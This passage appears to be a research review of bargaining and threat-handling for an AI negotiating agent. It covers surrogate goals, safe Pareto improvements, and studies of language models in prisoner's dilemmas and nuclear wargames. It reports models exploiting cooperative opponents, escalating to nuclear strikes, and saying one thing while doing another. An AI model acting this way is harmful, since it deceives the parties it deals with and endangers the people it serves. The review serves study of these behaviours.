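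In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who did not use it earned 22.1. A hospital group that can change suppliers has more power than one that depends on a single supplier. It may need to punish less, but it could also use that power to extort.

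### Agents that learn when to commit

An agent could avoid many of these problems by cooperating only when the other side has bound itself to do the same. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained AI agents to do this by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them as a joint plan. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out the plan; otherwise, all are free to act as they like.

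In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect whenever there was no joint commitment. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected. Zhu and colleagues conclude from these policies that the agents are robust against malicious opponents who always propose defection, since they would turn down the proposal and defect as well. Defecting in this case is protective withdrawal, which loses the agents nothing in that round and is not meant to reform the opponent.

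Commitments over several rounds can help even when each round is a contest. In another game, one player can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, and both get nothing if they make the same move. The agents learned to commit to taking turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

The method protects an agent from exploitation but does not stop it from exploiting others. The agents also accepted plans in which they defected while the other side cooperated. Two well-trained agents would block each other's one-sided plans, but a naive partner might agree to one, so the hospital agent would need a separate rule against accepting such plans. It would also need a way to enforce any plan it did accept. A contract and a court can provide this with a supplier, but an anonymous attacker offers no such guarantee.

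### Rules for limited punishment

Where no enforceable commitment is available, the agent may still need to punish. A punishment deters only if the offender loses more from it than the offence gained, but retaliation tends to grow if each reply does more harm than the action it answers. In the supplier game, an offender who defects against a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 3. If the agent retaliates after 80 per cent of defections, an offender who then returns to cooperation loses 2.4 on average, which is more than the offender gained but less than the victim lost. Every repeated prisoner's dilemma allows a punishment between these two amounts, because mutual cooperation has to be better than taking turns at exploiting each other.

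If the agent notices only half of all defections, the loss it imposes for each one it notices must exceed 4 to deter the offender. That is more than the harm done, so the agent would do better to improve its monitoring than to punish more harshly.

Small differences in proportion compound. If each side answers with 20 per cent more harm than it suffered, the tenth reply does about six times the original harm. If each side answers with 20 per cent less, the tenth reply does about 11 per cent of the original harm, and all the replies together never do more than four times the original harm, however long the exchange continues.

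The same problem affects agents that follow Baumann's proposal to match an opponent's level of cooperation. If each of two agents sees only 95 per cent of the other's cooperation, they fall from full cooperation to about 60 per cent after ten adjustments. If each adds 5 percentage points as a benefit of the doubt, they stay at full cooperation. Baumann suggests that an agent could estimate an opponent's cooperation from the opponent's actions or from its own results. Results can mislead, since a winter with many flu patients might look like neglect by the supplier.

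How long the agent should wait before punishing depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose, roughly as in Fudenberg's experiment, that a fifth of opponents always mean to defect, that the rest always mean to cooperate, and that one move in eight comes out as the opposite of what the player intended. A first defection then comes from a constant defector 64 per cent of the time, and a second in a row raises this to 92 per cent. If only one move in 100 goes wrong, the probability is already 96 per cent after the first defection, and waiting adds little. The agent should count offences over several months, so that an opponent cannot escape punishment by defecting every other month. It should not delay protective steps, such as blocking a compromised account, while it waits to punish.

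The agent should announce what it will punish, how severe the punishment can be and when it will end. For example, a supplier who knows that a payment will be one month late has less reason to prepare for a long dispute. Clifton notes that agents can build credibility by repeatedly doing what they said they would, and this applies to limits as well as threats. The agent should not promise to ignore every first offence, because an anonymous opponent could keep committing first offences under new names.

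Opponents may distrust random forgiveness, just as they may distrust random refusals. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes an alternative called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds and involves no chance. The paper recommends it partly because people can state it in plain language and use it as a guideline or a public policy.

Finally, the offender needs a way back to cooperation, because under permanent retaliation it gains nothing by reforming. Tit-for-tat has a milder form of this problem, since two players who are both defecting can each wait indefinitely for the other to cooperate first. The agent loses 1 by making the first move, but gains an extra 2 per round if cooperation resumes. With 20 rounds left, the offer is worth making if it has more than about a 2.5 per cent chance of success. The agent can improve that chance by offering to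 pay on time again once the offender takes a specific step, such as fixing the three oldest faults.

### When the opponent never adapts

Most of these rules don't help against a constant defector, and some lose the agent many points. The table shows the effect of adding each one to tit-for-tat in a 100-round game without mistakes.

| Addition to tit-for-tat | Agent's total against a constant defector |
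|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| Wait for a second defection before responding | 98 |
| Make five offers to resume cooperation | 94 |
| Overlook 30% of defections at random | 69 |
| Pay 1 to punish each defection from the second round on | 0 |

Punishment of any size is unlikely to change the behavior of an opponent who cannot be bargained with, and announcing it doesn't help. The agent can still find out at little risk whether the opponent adapts by waiting once and making a few offers. Random forgiveness leads to growing losses because it never stops, so the agent should limit how often it forgives an opponent who shows no sign of changing. Once it reaches the limit, it should keep its protective measures in place, stop punishing, and wait for the opponent to make the next move. Punishment might still be worthwhile if other suppliers are watching and would learn from it, but the agent then has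 to justify it by its effect on them.

An extorter who has left a fixed program running needs a different response, because the program still reacts to each move but nobody will change it. If the group has no other supplier and no one else is watching, complying brings 1.91 per round and refusing brings 1. If another supplier offers terms worth more than 1.91, the group should leave without trying to punish the extorter.

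## Reducing the harm done when a threat is carried out

Some attackers will carry out their threats no matter how well the hospital agent judges when to pay and when to refuse. One may have committed to erasing the patient records because it expected the group to pay, and another may have mistaken a firm refusal for a bluff. Researchers have looked for ways to make such conflicts less harmful without changing how often either side gives in.

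### Giving attackers a harmless target

One way to reduce the harm is to draw threats away from what the principal values and towards a harmless surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it the following year in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In the post's example, Alice might face death threats from an extortionist, so she changes her goals to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her, and if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

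Suppose the hospital group stores an archive of random numbers on the same network as the patient records. Nobody needs the archive, but the group builds its agent to treat losing it as seriously as losing the records. Clifton adds such a target to the earlier threat game, this time with an attacker who always carries out a refused threat.

| Outcome | Hospital group | How the agent values it | Attacker |
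|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to the records, and the agent pays | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Threat to the records, refusal, attack | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Threat to the archive, and the agent pays | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Threat to the archive, refusal, attack | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

If the agent pays the ransom half the time, the group loses 7.5 on average from a threat to the records, but only 2.5 from a threat to the archive, all of it in ransoms. Baumann acknowledges that a surrogate goal does not stop extortionists from taking resources.

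The method depends on the agent giving in to threats against the archive as readily as it would to threats against the records. The group would lose nothing if a threat to the archive were carried out, but an attacker who expected the agent to refuse every such threat would go back to threatening the records.

### Making the new threat cheaper and believable

If the attacker loses the same amount by carrying out either threat, it has no reason to prefer the archive threat. Clifton therefore sets the attacker's loss from carrying out the archive threat at 1.9 instead of 2. The attacker then does equally well with either threat if the agent gives in, and slightly better with the archive threat if the agent refuses.

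The attacker must also believe that the agent cares about the archive, because otherwise a threat to erase it brings no money. A bigger discount can make up for some doubt about this, or for an agent that is slightly less willing to pay for the archive than for the records. The table assumes that the agent pays for the records half the time.

| Attacker's cost of erasing the archive | How sure the attacker must be that the agent cares | How much less often the agent can pay for the archive | A threat to the archive is profitable if the agent pays more than |
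|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 99% | 0.7 percentage points | 28% of the time |
| 1.5 | 92% | 3.8 percentage points | 23% of the time |
| 1 | 83% | 8.3 percentage points | 17% of the time |

The last column shows the disadvantage of a discount. Threats to the records are profitable only if the agent pays more than 29 per cent of the time, so a surrogate that attackers lose less by attacking invites extortion that would not otherwise have been worthwhile. It can also raise the ransom. If an attack is certain unless the agent pays, and the two sides split equally what they save by avoiding it, an attacker who would lose 2 by going ahead gets 4, and one who would lose 1 gets 4.5.

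The agent may need a discount anyway because it does not know the attacker's costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) gives the target's average gain from a surrogate goal as

p · T · P(θS > θO),

where p is the chance that the attacker carries out the threat, T is the harm, and the last term is the probability that the attacker finds the surrogate a better target than the original. Suppose the agent's estimate of the difference in cost could be wrong by up to 1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A discount of 0.1 then diverts 55 per cent of attackers, a discount of 0.5 diverts 75 per cent, and a discount of 1 diverts all of them. If p is 0.2 and T is 10, the average gain is 1.1, 1.5 or 2, before subtracting the effect of higher ransoms.

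It is hard to convince an attacker that the agent cares about something useless. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people infer an agent's values mainly from its actions. If an agent ignores random numbers, attackers have no reason to believe it cares about them, but spending a lot to protect them wastes its principal's money. He hopes designers can make the goals of advanced AI systems visible to everyone. Clifton suggests that the agent might use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to prove that it has the goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat.

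Another difficulty is that the hospital group's managers know the archive is worthless. If they can overrule the agent and block the payment, an attacker will expect them to do so. To make the goal believable, the managers would have to let the agent spend real money protecting random numbers, which a hospital board would probably be reluctant to allow.

### Choosing the surrogate

Baumann wants a surrogate goal that rarely matters unless someone makes a threat, so he chose a very specific sphere. He also considers a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The agent would then need to reliably distinguish threats from hard bargaining.

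The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both. Even when the goals are separate, an attacker might threaten both to increase the pressure. On the hospital network, a single command might erase both the records and the archive. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If the agent cared about the archive in proportion to its size, an attacker could raise the stakes by threatening more of it instead of threatening the records too.

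The two targets should stay about equally vulnerable as circumstances change. If the hospitals install better backups for the records, they need to protect the archive equally well, or it becomes an easy target and attracts more extortion. If they protect the archive better than the records, attackers return to the records. Baumann also warns against changes that leave attackers worse off, because attackers might punish the change itself by harming what the victim originally cared about.

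An agent that now cares about the archive has a reason to protect it with another surrogate. Clifton notes that repeating this could make the target give up much more, since each new goal has to be more attractive to threaten than the last. If each round lowered the attacker's cost by 0.1, ten rounds would cut it from 2 to 1. Baumann proposes that the agent commit to making no further changes. The hospital group could give its agent no authority to change its own goals.

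Choosing a surrogate is harder when there are other potential victims. If Alice's relatives each adopt a different surrogate, an extortionist may still prefer to threaten her life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once. Hospitals that share a laboratory would face the same problem if each chose its own archive as a surrogate.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. The surrogate goal was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In one version, the company threatens to spend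 a sum of money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and in the other it threatens to burn the same sum. A model that has adopted the surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats.

The researchers first had to adjust how the models behaved without a surrogate goal. In early trials some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to severe and credible threats and ignore empty ones. The experiment shows how closely a model can copy a given pattern of responses, not how it would respond to extortion without such instructions.

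They compared four methods:

- Prompting: one set of instructions explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- Three-step scaffolding: a program asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, then to translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally to respond to the translation. Each request starts afresh, without the text of the earlier ones.
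- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator: the program is the same, but a specially trained model does the translation.

The three-step method uses separate requests, so the model that makes the decision sees only an ordinary threat. A model told that it faced a surrogate threat could infer that refusing would not harm its user, and might be less likely to give in.

Fine-tuning matched responses to the two kinds of threat most closely. Three-step scaffolding was slightly worse, and prompting was much worse. This ranking held across the models, but GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points in how often a model gives in. Even that could matter in the hospital example. If the agent paid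 for the archive 47 per cent of the time instead of 50, erasing it would have to cost the attacker no more than 1.6.

The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making such a threat. A model should not, for example, waste its user's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Three-step scaffolding changed responses by at most about 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. A prompt that let the model reason step by step changed them by slightly over 5 per cent, fine-tuning by about 9 per cent, and a prompt that did not allow such reasoning by more than 10 per cent.

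Prompting also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and it made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4 did not lose ability, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on these measures. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it leaves a model's other behaviour almost unchanged.

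The models were old when the paper appeared in April 2026. All the fine-tuning was done on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Current models may follow a single prompt more precisely, but the reason for separate requests may apply even more to them, since a more capable model is more likely to work out that the surrogate threat is harmless.

The models in the experiment could only give in or refuse, but a real agent has other options. For example, if an attacker threatens the hospital's records, the hospital agent could warn doctors to print patient charts. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for an archive of random numbers. The experiment also had no attacker, so it offers no evidence about whether extortionists would switch targets. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

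### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The parties do not need to agree on a fair split or on how the dispute would otherwise have ended.

Countries could also simulate a war instead of fighting it. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100, country A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 50 to A and 30 to B on average. In a version that Clifton takes from Powell, both countries trust a simulator that gives A the same 60 per cent chance, and they let a single run decide who gets the territory. This is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, because neither side suffers the losses of a real war. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

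*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a version that needs no simulator. In its example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Before choosing, they agree to write their choices on paper, reveal them simultaneously, and then do whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of choices.

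| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announcement", they draw lots for the whole seaway, including the parts each already owned. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1. The first country has a two-thirds chance of winning, so it averages 5 and the second averages 2. If both write "navy", they go to war half the time and otherwise share control, for an average payoff of −4. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a 5/8 chance of war and a payoff of −5.5 for this case, but those figures do not fit their own payoff formula.

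Under that formula, every payoff in the agreement is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. The countries therefore have the same reasons as before for choosing each option, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will make the same choices. If they do, neither country can end up worse off on average. Outsiders can check afterwards whether both did as they promised, without seeing how either makes its decisions. This makes the method more practical for people, who cannot prove that they have adopted a surrogate goal.

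*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds a way to replace destruction with a payment. In its version of Chicken, two drivers get a total of 6 unless both drive straight on, in which case each gets −9. They agree that if both choose to drive on, they will instead swerve and pay out a total of 24, which also leaves each at −9. The payment goes to an outsider who bought the right to it beforehand. If the outsider expects each driver to choose to drive on one time in six, that right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the drivers share the proceeds. The agreement prevents the crash while leaving the drivers with the same reasons to swerve.

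With such an outsider, an improvement exists in almost every game except those in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The proof assumes that the parties can transfer value freely and that the outsider cannot influence their choices. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes to test methods without an outsider. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common, but it also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because the players could argue over how to share the gain.

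### When each side would agree

Reducing the harm done by conflict can make people bargain harder. Suppose the hospital group and its software supplier agree that if their talks over the disputed 100 fail, a retired judge will decide the case at a cost of 1 to each side, instead of the 10 each would spend on a trial. The range of settlements that both prefer to a ruling shrinks from 40–60 to 49–51. If talks used to fail one time in five, the two sides lost 4 in total on average. Even if talks now always fail, they lose only 2. But if the judge costs each side 5 and talks always fail, they lose 10, which is more than they lost on average before the agreement.

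*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) examines when each party would agree to such a change. A party may worry that the other will join the agreement and demand more because a clash has become less dangerous. It may also worry that the other will stay out and demand more anyway. The two may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

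The agenda proposes two possible conditions for preventing higher demands. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have if the other side had not joined. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known from the start that the other side would not join. An agent might demand 60 per cent because it expects the other side to join, and keep that demand even if the other side does not. If it would have demanded only 50 per cent with foreknowledge, it meets the first condition but not the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled which condition is necessary.

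If foreknowledge independence is necessary, the order of decisions matters. Suppose the hospital group's managers know that attackers will threaten only the archive, so they tell the agent to refuse all demands. They have set the policy with nothing at stake, and attackers have a reason to go back to threatening the records. If the group instead gives the agent its surrogate goal first and then lets it decide when to pay, the agent decides as though a real loss were possible.

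Agents can keep their original demands but agree on a fallback in case those demands clash. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a proof that, under some conditions, each agent has its own reason to agree to this if the agents are sufficiently transparent to each other. Suppose two agents each demand 60 out of 100. Fighting would leave each with 10, and either could get 40 by conceding. If the fallback gives each of them 40, both avoid the fight, but neither gains by counting on the fallback instead of conceding, since conceding would also have given it 40.

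The proof assumes that the agents choose their commitments independently and can verify what the others would have done in other circumstances. It also assumes that no agent expects others to stay out of the agreement and bargain harder against those who join. The agenda treats these assumptions as open to question. It reports that one of the proof's algorithms needs changing because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

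Developers could also rule out such agreements by accident. In an example from the agenda, a developer prohibits an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war has killed everyone who could approve, the system can never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, but the system might misjudge when that exception applies. The hospital group can avoid the problem by choosing the goal itself before it deploys the agent.

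There is still little evidence on how AI systems handle these choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a brief first report on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and says that a lack of staff is holding back the work.

### Which adversaries would switch targets

A surrogate goal works best against an attacker who uses harm only to get something else. A criminal who pretends to be irrational wants money, and will threaten whatever brings in the most for the least effort. The same is true of a stubborn attacker who demands a fixed sum and will carry out the threat if the agent refuses. This attacker can threaten the archive instead of the hospitals and be just as stubborn about it, and the hospitals will be unharmed if the agent refuses.

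Some attackers also profit from the harm itself. A thief who could sell the patient records for 2 after a refusal would lose that income by threatening random numbers instead, because nobody would buy them. A value-maximizing actor, such as the intruder who objects to animal research, may want publicity as well as concessions, and erasing a useless archive attracts little publicity. To divert these attackers, the group would have to offer a surrogate with a similar benefit to them, which might encourage further attacks.

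A person defending a sacred value might take the offer of a substitute target as mockery. A symbol that both sides take seriously might be a better target than an archive of random numbers, because people already react strongly to attacks on symbols. Baumann suggests, while calling the comparison debatable, that anger at the burning of flags or holy books works somewhat like a surrogate goal, because it draws hostility away from the country or religion itself.

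The methods differ most against an adversary who cannot keep a deal. Hospitals that pay such an attacker and still lose the records are down 15, as before. If the attacker had instead threatened the archive and erased it after being paid, they would lose only the ransom of 5. A surrogate goal still helps in this case because it doesn't require the attacker to keep a promise. Simulated conflict works only if the loser accepts the result, so it would need a court or some other way to enforce it.

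Announcing a surrogate goal will not change the behavior of a program that follows a fixed rule. For example, ransomware that encrypts every file it finds will encrypt the records too. The goal could help only if the program's author learned of it early enough to design the attack around it.

Someone who wants the harm itself has no reason to switch to a harmless substitute. Suppose such an attacker values each unit of damage to the hospitals at 1 and spends 2 on an attack that does 10 in damage. The attack is worth 8 to them, so they would accept a substitute only if it hurt the hospitals by at least 8. An agreement could save the two sides at most the 2 that the attack costs, and the group would have to harm its own patients to save it. If the attack cost nothing, one side's gain would equal the other's loss, so no agreement could help both. The hospitals therefore have to rely on making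 such attacks fail.

An attacker may also ignore the surrogate because they have not heard of it or do not believe in it. Baumann argues that the target is then no worse off than it would be without the surrogate, provided it still responds to threats against its original goal as before. This would not hold if the designer, to steer attackers towards the archive, had made the agent less willing to pay for the records. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a change and warn that it may cause the agent to respond badly to attackers who overlook the surrogate.

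The benefit depends on how many attackers switch to the substitute target. If 40 per cent do and the agent gives in half the time, the average loss per threat falls from 7.5 to 5.5. That gain disappears if the substitute increases the number of threats by more than about 36 per cent.

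## Testing whether an agent is exploited or too ready to fight

After a hospital group decides how its agent should respond to threats and cheating, it has to check that the agent behaves that way. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language will normally run on a large language model, and a model that follows its instructions in a calm exchange may act differently when an attacker sets a deadline. Researchers have tested language models mainly in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and simulated international crises.

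### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google played against each other and against well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat. Anthropic's Claude joined for the last tournament. The payoffs were the same as in the supplier game. The models gave a written reason for each of their nearly 32,000 moves.

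After each round, a match ended with a fixed probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament, and the models knew the figure. This probability determines whether a player gains by defecting. Against an opponent who retaliates permanently, a player who defects gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of ending is 10 per cent, nine more rounds follow on average, so the expected loss is 18. If it is 75 per cent, only a third of a round follows on average, so the expected loss is about 0.7.

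Most tournaments had five phases and began with two copies of each strategy. Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros divided each strategy's score by the average, squared the result, multiplied the strategy's number of copies by it, and rounded. A strategy that kept scoring 30 per cent below average would typically fall from two copies to one after the first phase and disappear after the second.

OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's, which Payne and Alloui-Cros say had "catastrophic" results in hostile settings. In one tournament, Google's Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. Gemini exploited players who kept cooperating and retaliated against those who defected. But cooperation does not fully explain OpenAI's losses, because Claude cooperated even more and still did better than OpenAI's model when the two met.

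The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and are now old. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so which strategies died out may have been a matter of chance. None of their ten standard strategies always defected, although an opponent that did would test most directly whether a model lets itself be exploited.

Later studies suggest that a hospital group cannot assume a new model will behave like the last one. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models' cooperation varies by company and by generation.

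Some models make the opposite mistake and defect too readily. *SODE* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of Qwen3, which calculated that if its opponent cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting. Defecting is always better in this calculation, which covers only one round and ignores how the opponent will respond in the next.

A model can also exploit others. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's reasoning sentence by sentence in a game against an opponent that always cooperates. Once the model had worked out that its opponent was this kind of player, its probability of defecting rose sharply. A hospital agent that reasoned like this would start paying its most tolerant suppliers late.

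### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Wargames give a model more ways to escalate than a prisoner's dilemma does. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

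*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, each between two models leading opposing imaginary nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time.

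The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The value was 0 for returning all forces to their starting positions, 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and 450 for a first nuclear strike on a military target.

Nine games were open-ended, apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

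| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could push it without much risk. With a deadline, it escalated further, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that the alternative to using a nuclear weapon was "certain strategic defeat", used one and won.

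Opponents misjudged GPT-5.2 because of its earlier restraint. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have misjudged it in the same way.

Threats seldom made opponents back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them. Many of these actions were only announcements or deployments. When nuclear weapons were actually used, the rate was 18 per cent according to the paper's text, but 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) according to a table. Payne's short article about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), wrongly gives the 25 per cent figure for actual use.

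The models also made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with similar success rates. Without a comparison with turns on which nobody had made a threat, these rates cannot show whether threats helped or did harm.

The models sometimes de-escalated by using less force, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

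Gemini's play resembled the madman strategy. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with more than 70 per cent for the other two models, and it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It also had the fewest wins, 4 out of 12, which fits McManus's finding that a reputation for madness rarely helps. However, Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini's persona came partly from the instructions.

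### Did restraint lose, or did the rules reward escalation?

Payne concludes that restraint invited aggression. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held 57 per cent of the total nuclear power and still lost every game against another model. Claude's written reasoning supports his conclusion, because Claude repeatedly cited GPT-5.2's record of backing down as a reason to press harder.

But the rules made restraint a losing strategy. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A side that conceded could lose territory but never gain any, and neither side earned points for a settlement. The rules also discounted threats against cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

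The instructions also discouraged concessions. According to one scenario, the country would lose its allies if it backed down, and according to another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The hospital group therefore can't learn much from the unused concessions about whether a model would concede when a concession could help it.

When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side escalated in 40 turns beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The people of both countries would have preferred this to any game that ended in nuclear strikes, but one side narrowly lost under the game's scoring. When Claude played itself, nuclear weapons were used on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Two restrained agents can therefore do well together even if each is vulnerable to a more aggressive opponent.

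Whenever a model chose an action worth 125 or more, the simulation's accident rule had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The opponent did not learn that this was an accident. The simulation ended in all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated the action it had chosen, worth 950 in one case and 725 in the other.

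*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more aggressive and that Payne's totals count accidents as the models' behaviour. Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. With a 10 per cent risk per turn, a side that stays at the nuclear level for ten turns has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. The critique is right that these two outcomes do not show that GPT-5.2 was willing to start an all-out nuclear war. But the accident rule does not explain the actions GPT-5.2 did choose, which were already extreme.

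The critique also faults press coverage for often repeating that the models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. At least one side used them in 95 per cent of games, but they made up at most 11 per cent of the most aggressive model's actions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the misleading version while criticising the study on other grounds. It argues that no government would let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch. This is a reasonable objection to alarm about nuclear war, but it doesn't apply to the hospital group, which has already authorised its agent to negotiate.

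Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a gap at least as large as GPT-5.2's would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, and some had higher stakes, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute, in which the players could write any move they liked. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

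They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause escalation. They tried each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its objectives and its lack of a fixed menu, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying these two features separately.

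Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, reports simulations with more detailed scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan. Most ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining after severe damage. But Keay required his models to weigh escalation against restraint, so his results depend on his design too. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' escalation on the strategic writings they learn from. They add that we can learn something about models from games between them, but little about human leaders. That limitation doesn't matter to a hospital group that wants to know about its own model.

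Payne's games show that an agent known for unconditional restraint loses to opponents who gain by pressuring it. But the games are not evidence of how the same models would act when both sides could gain from a deal, as they could in most of the hospital agent's disputes.

### How far the wording changes the result

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in Payne's open-ended games, but Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found nearly the opposite of that restraint in a different game. Each model made a single decision, in the tenth and last round of a contest against a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in all 30 English runs even when its side already controlled 55 per cent of the resources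 and the opponent 10 per cent.

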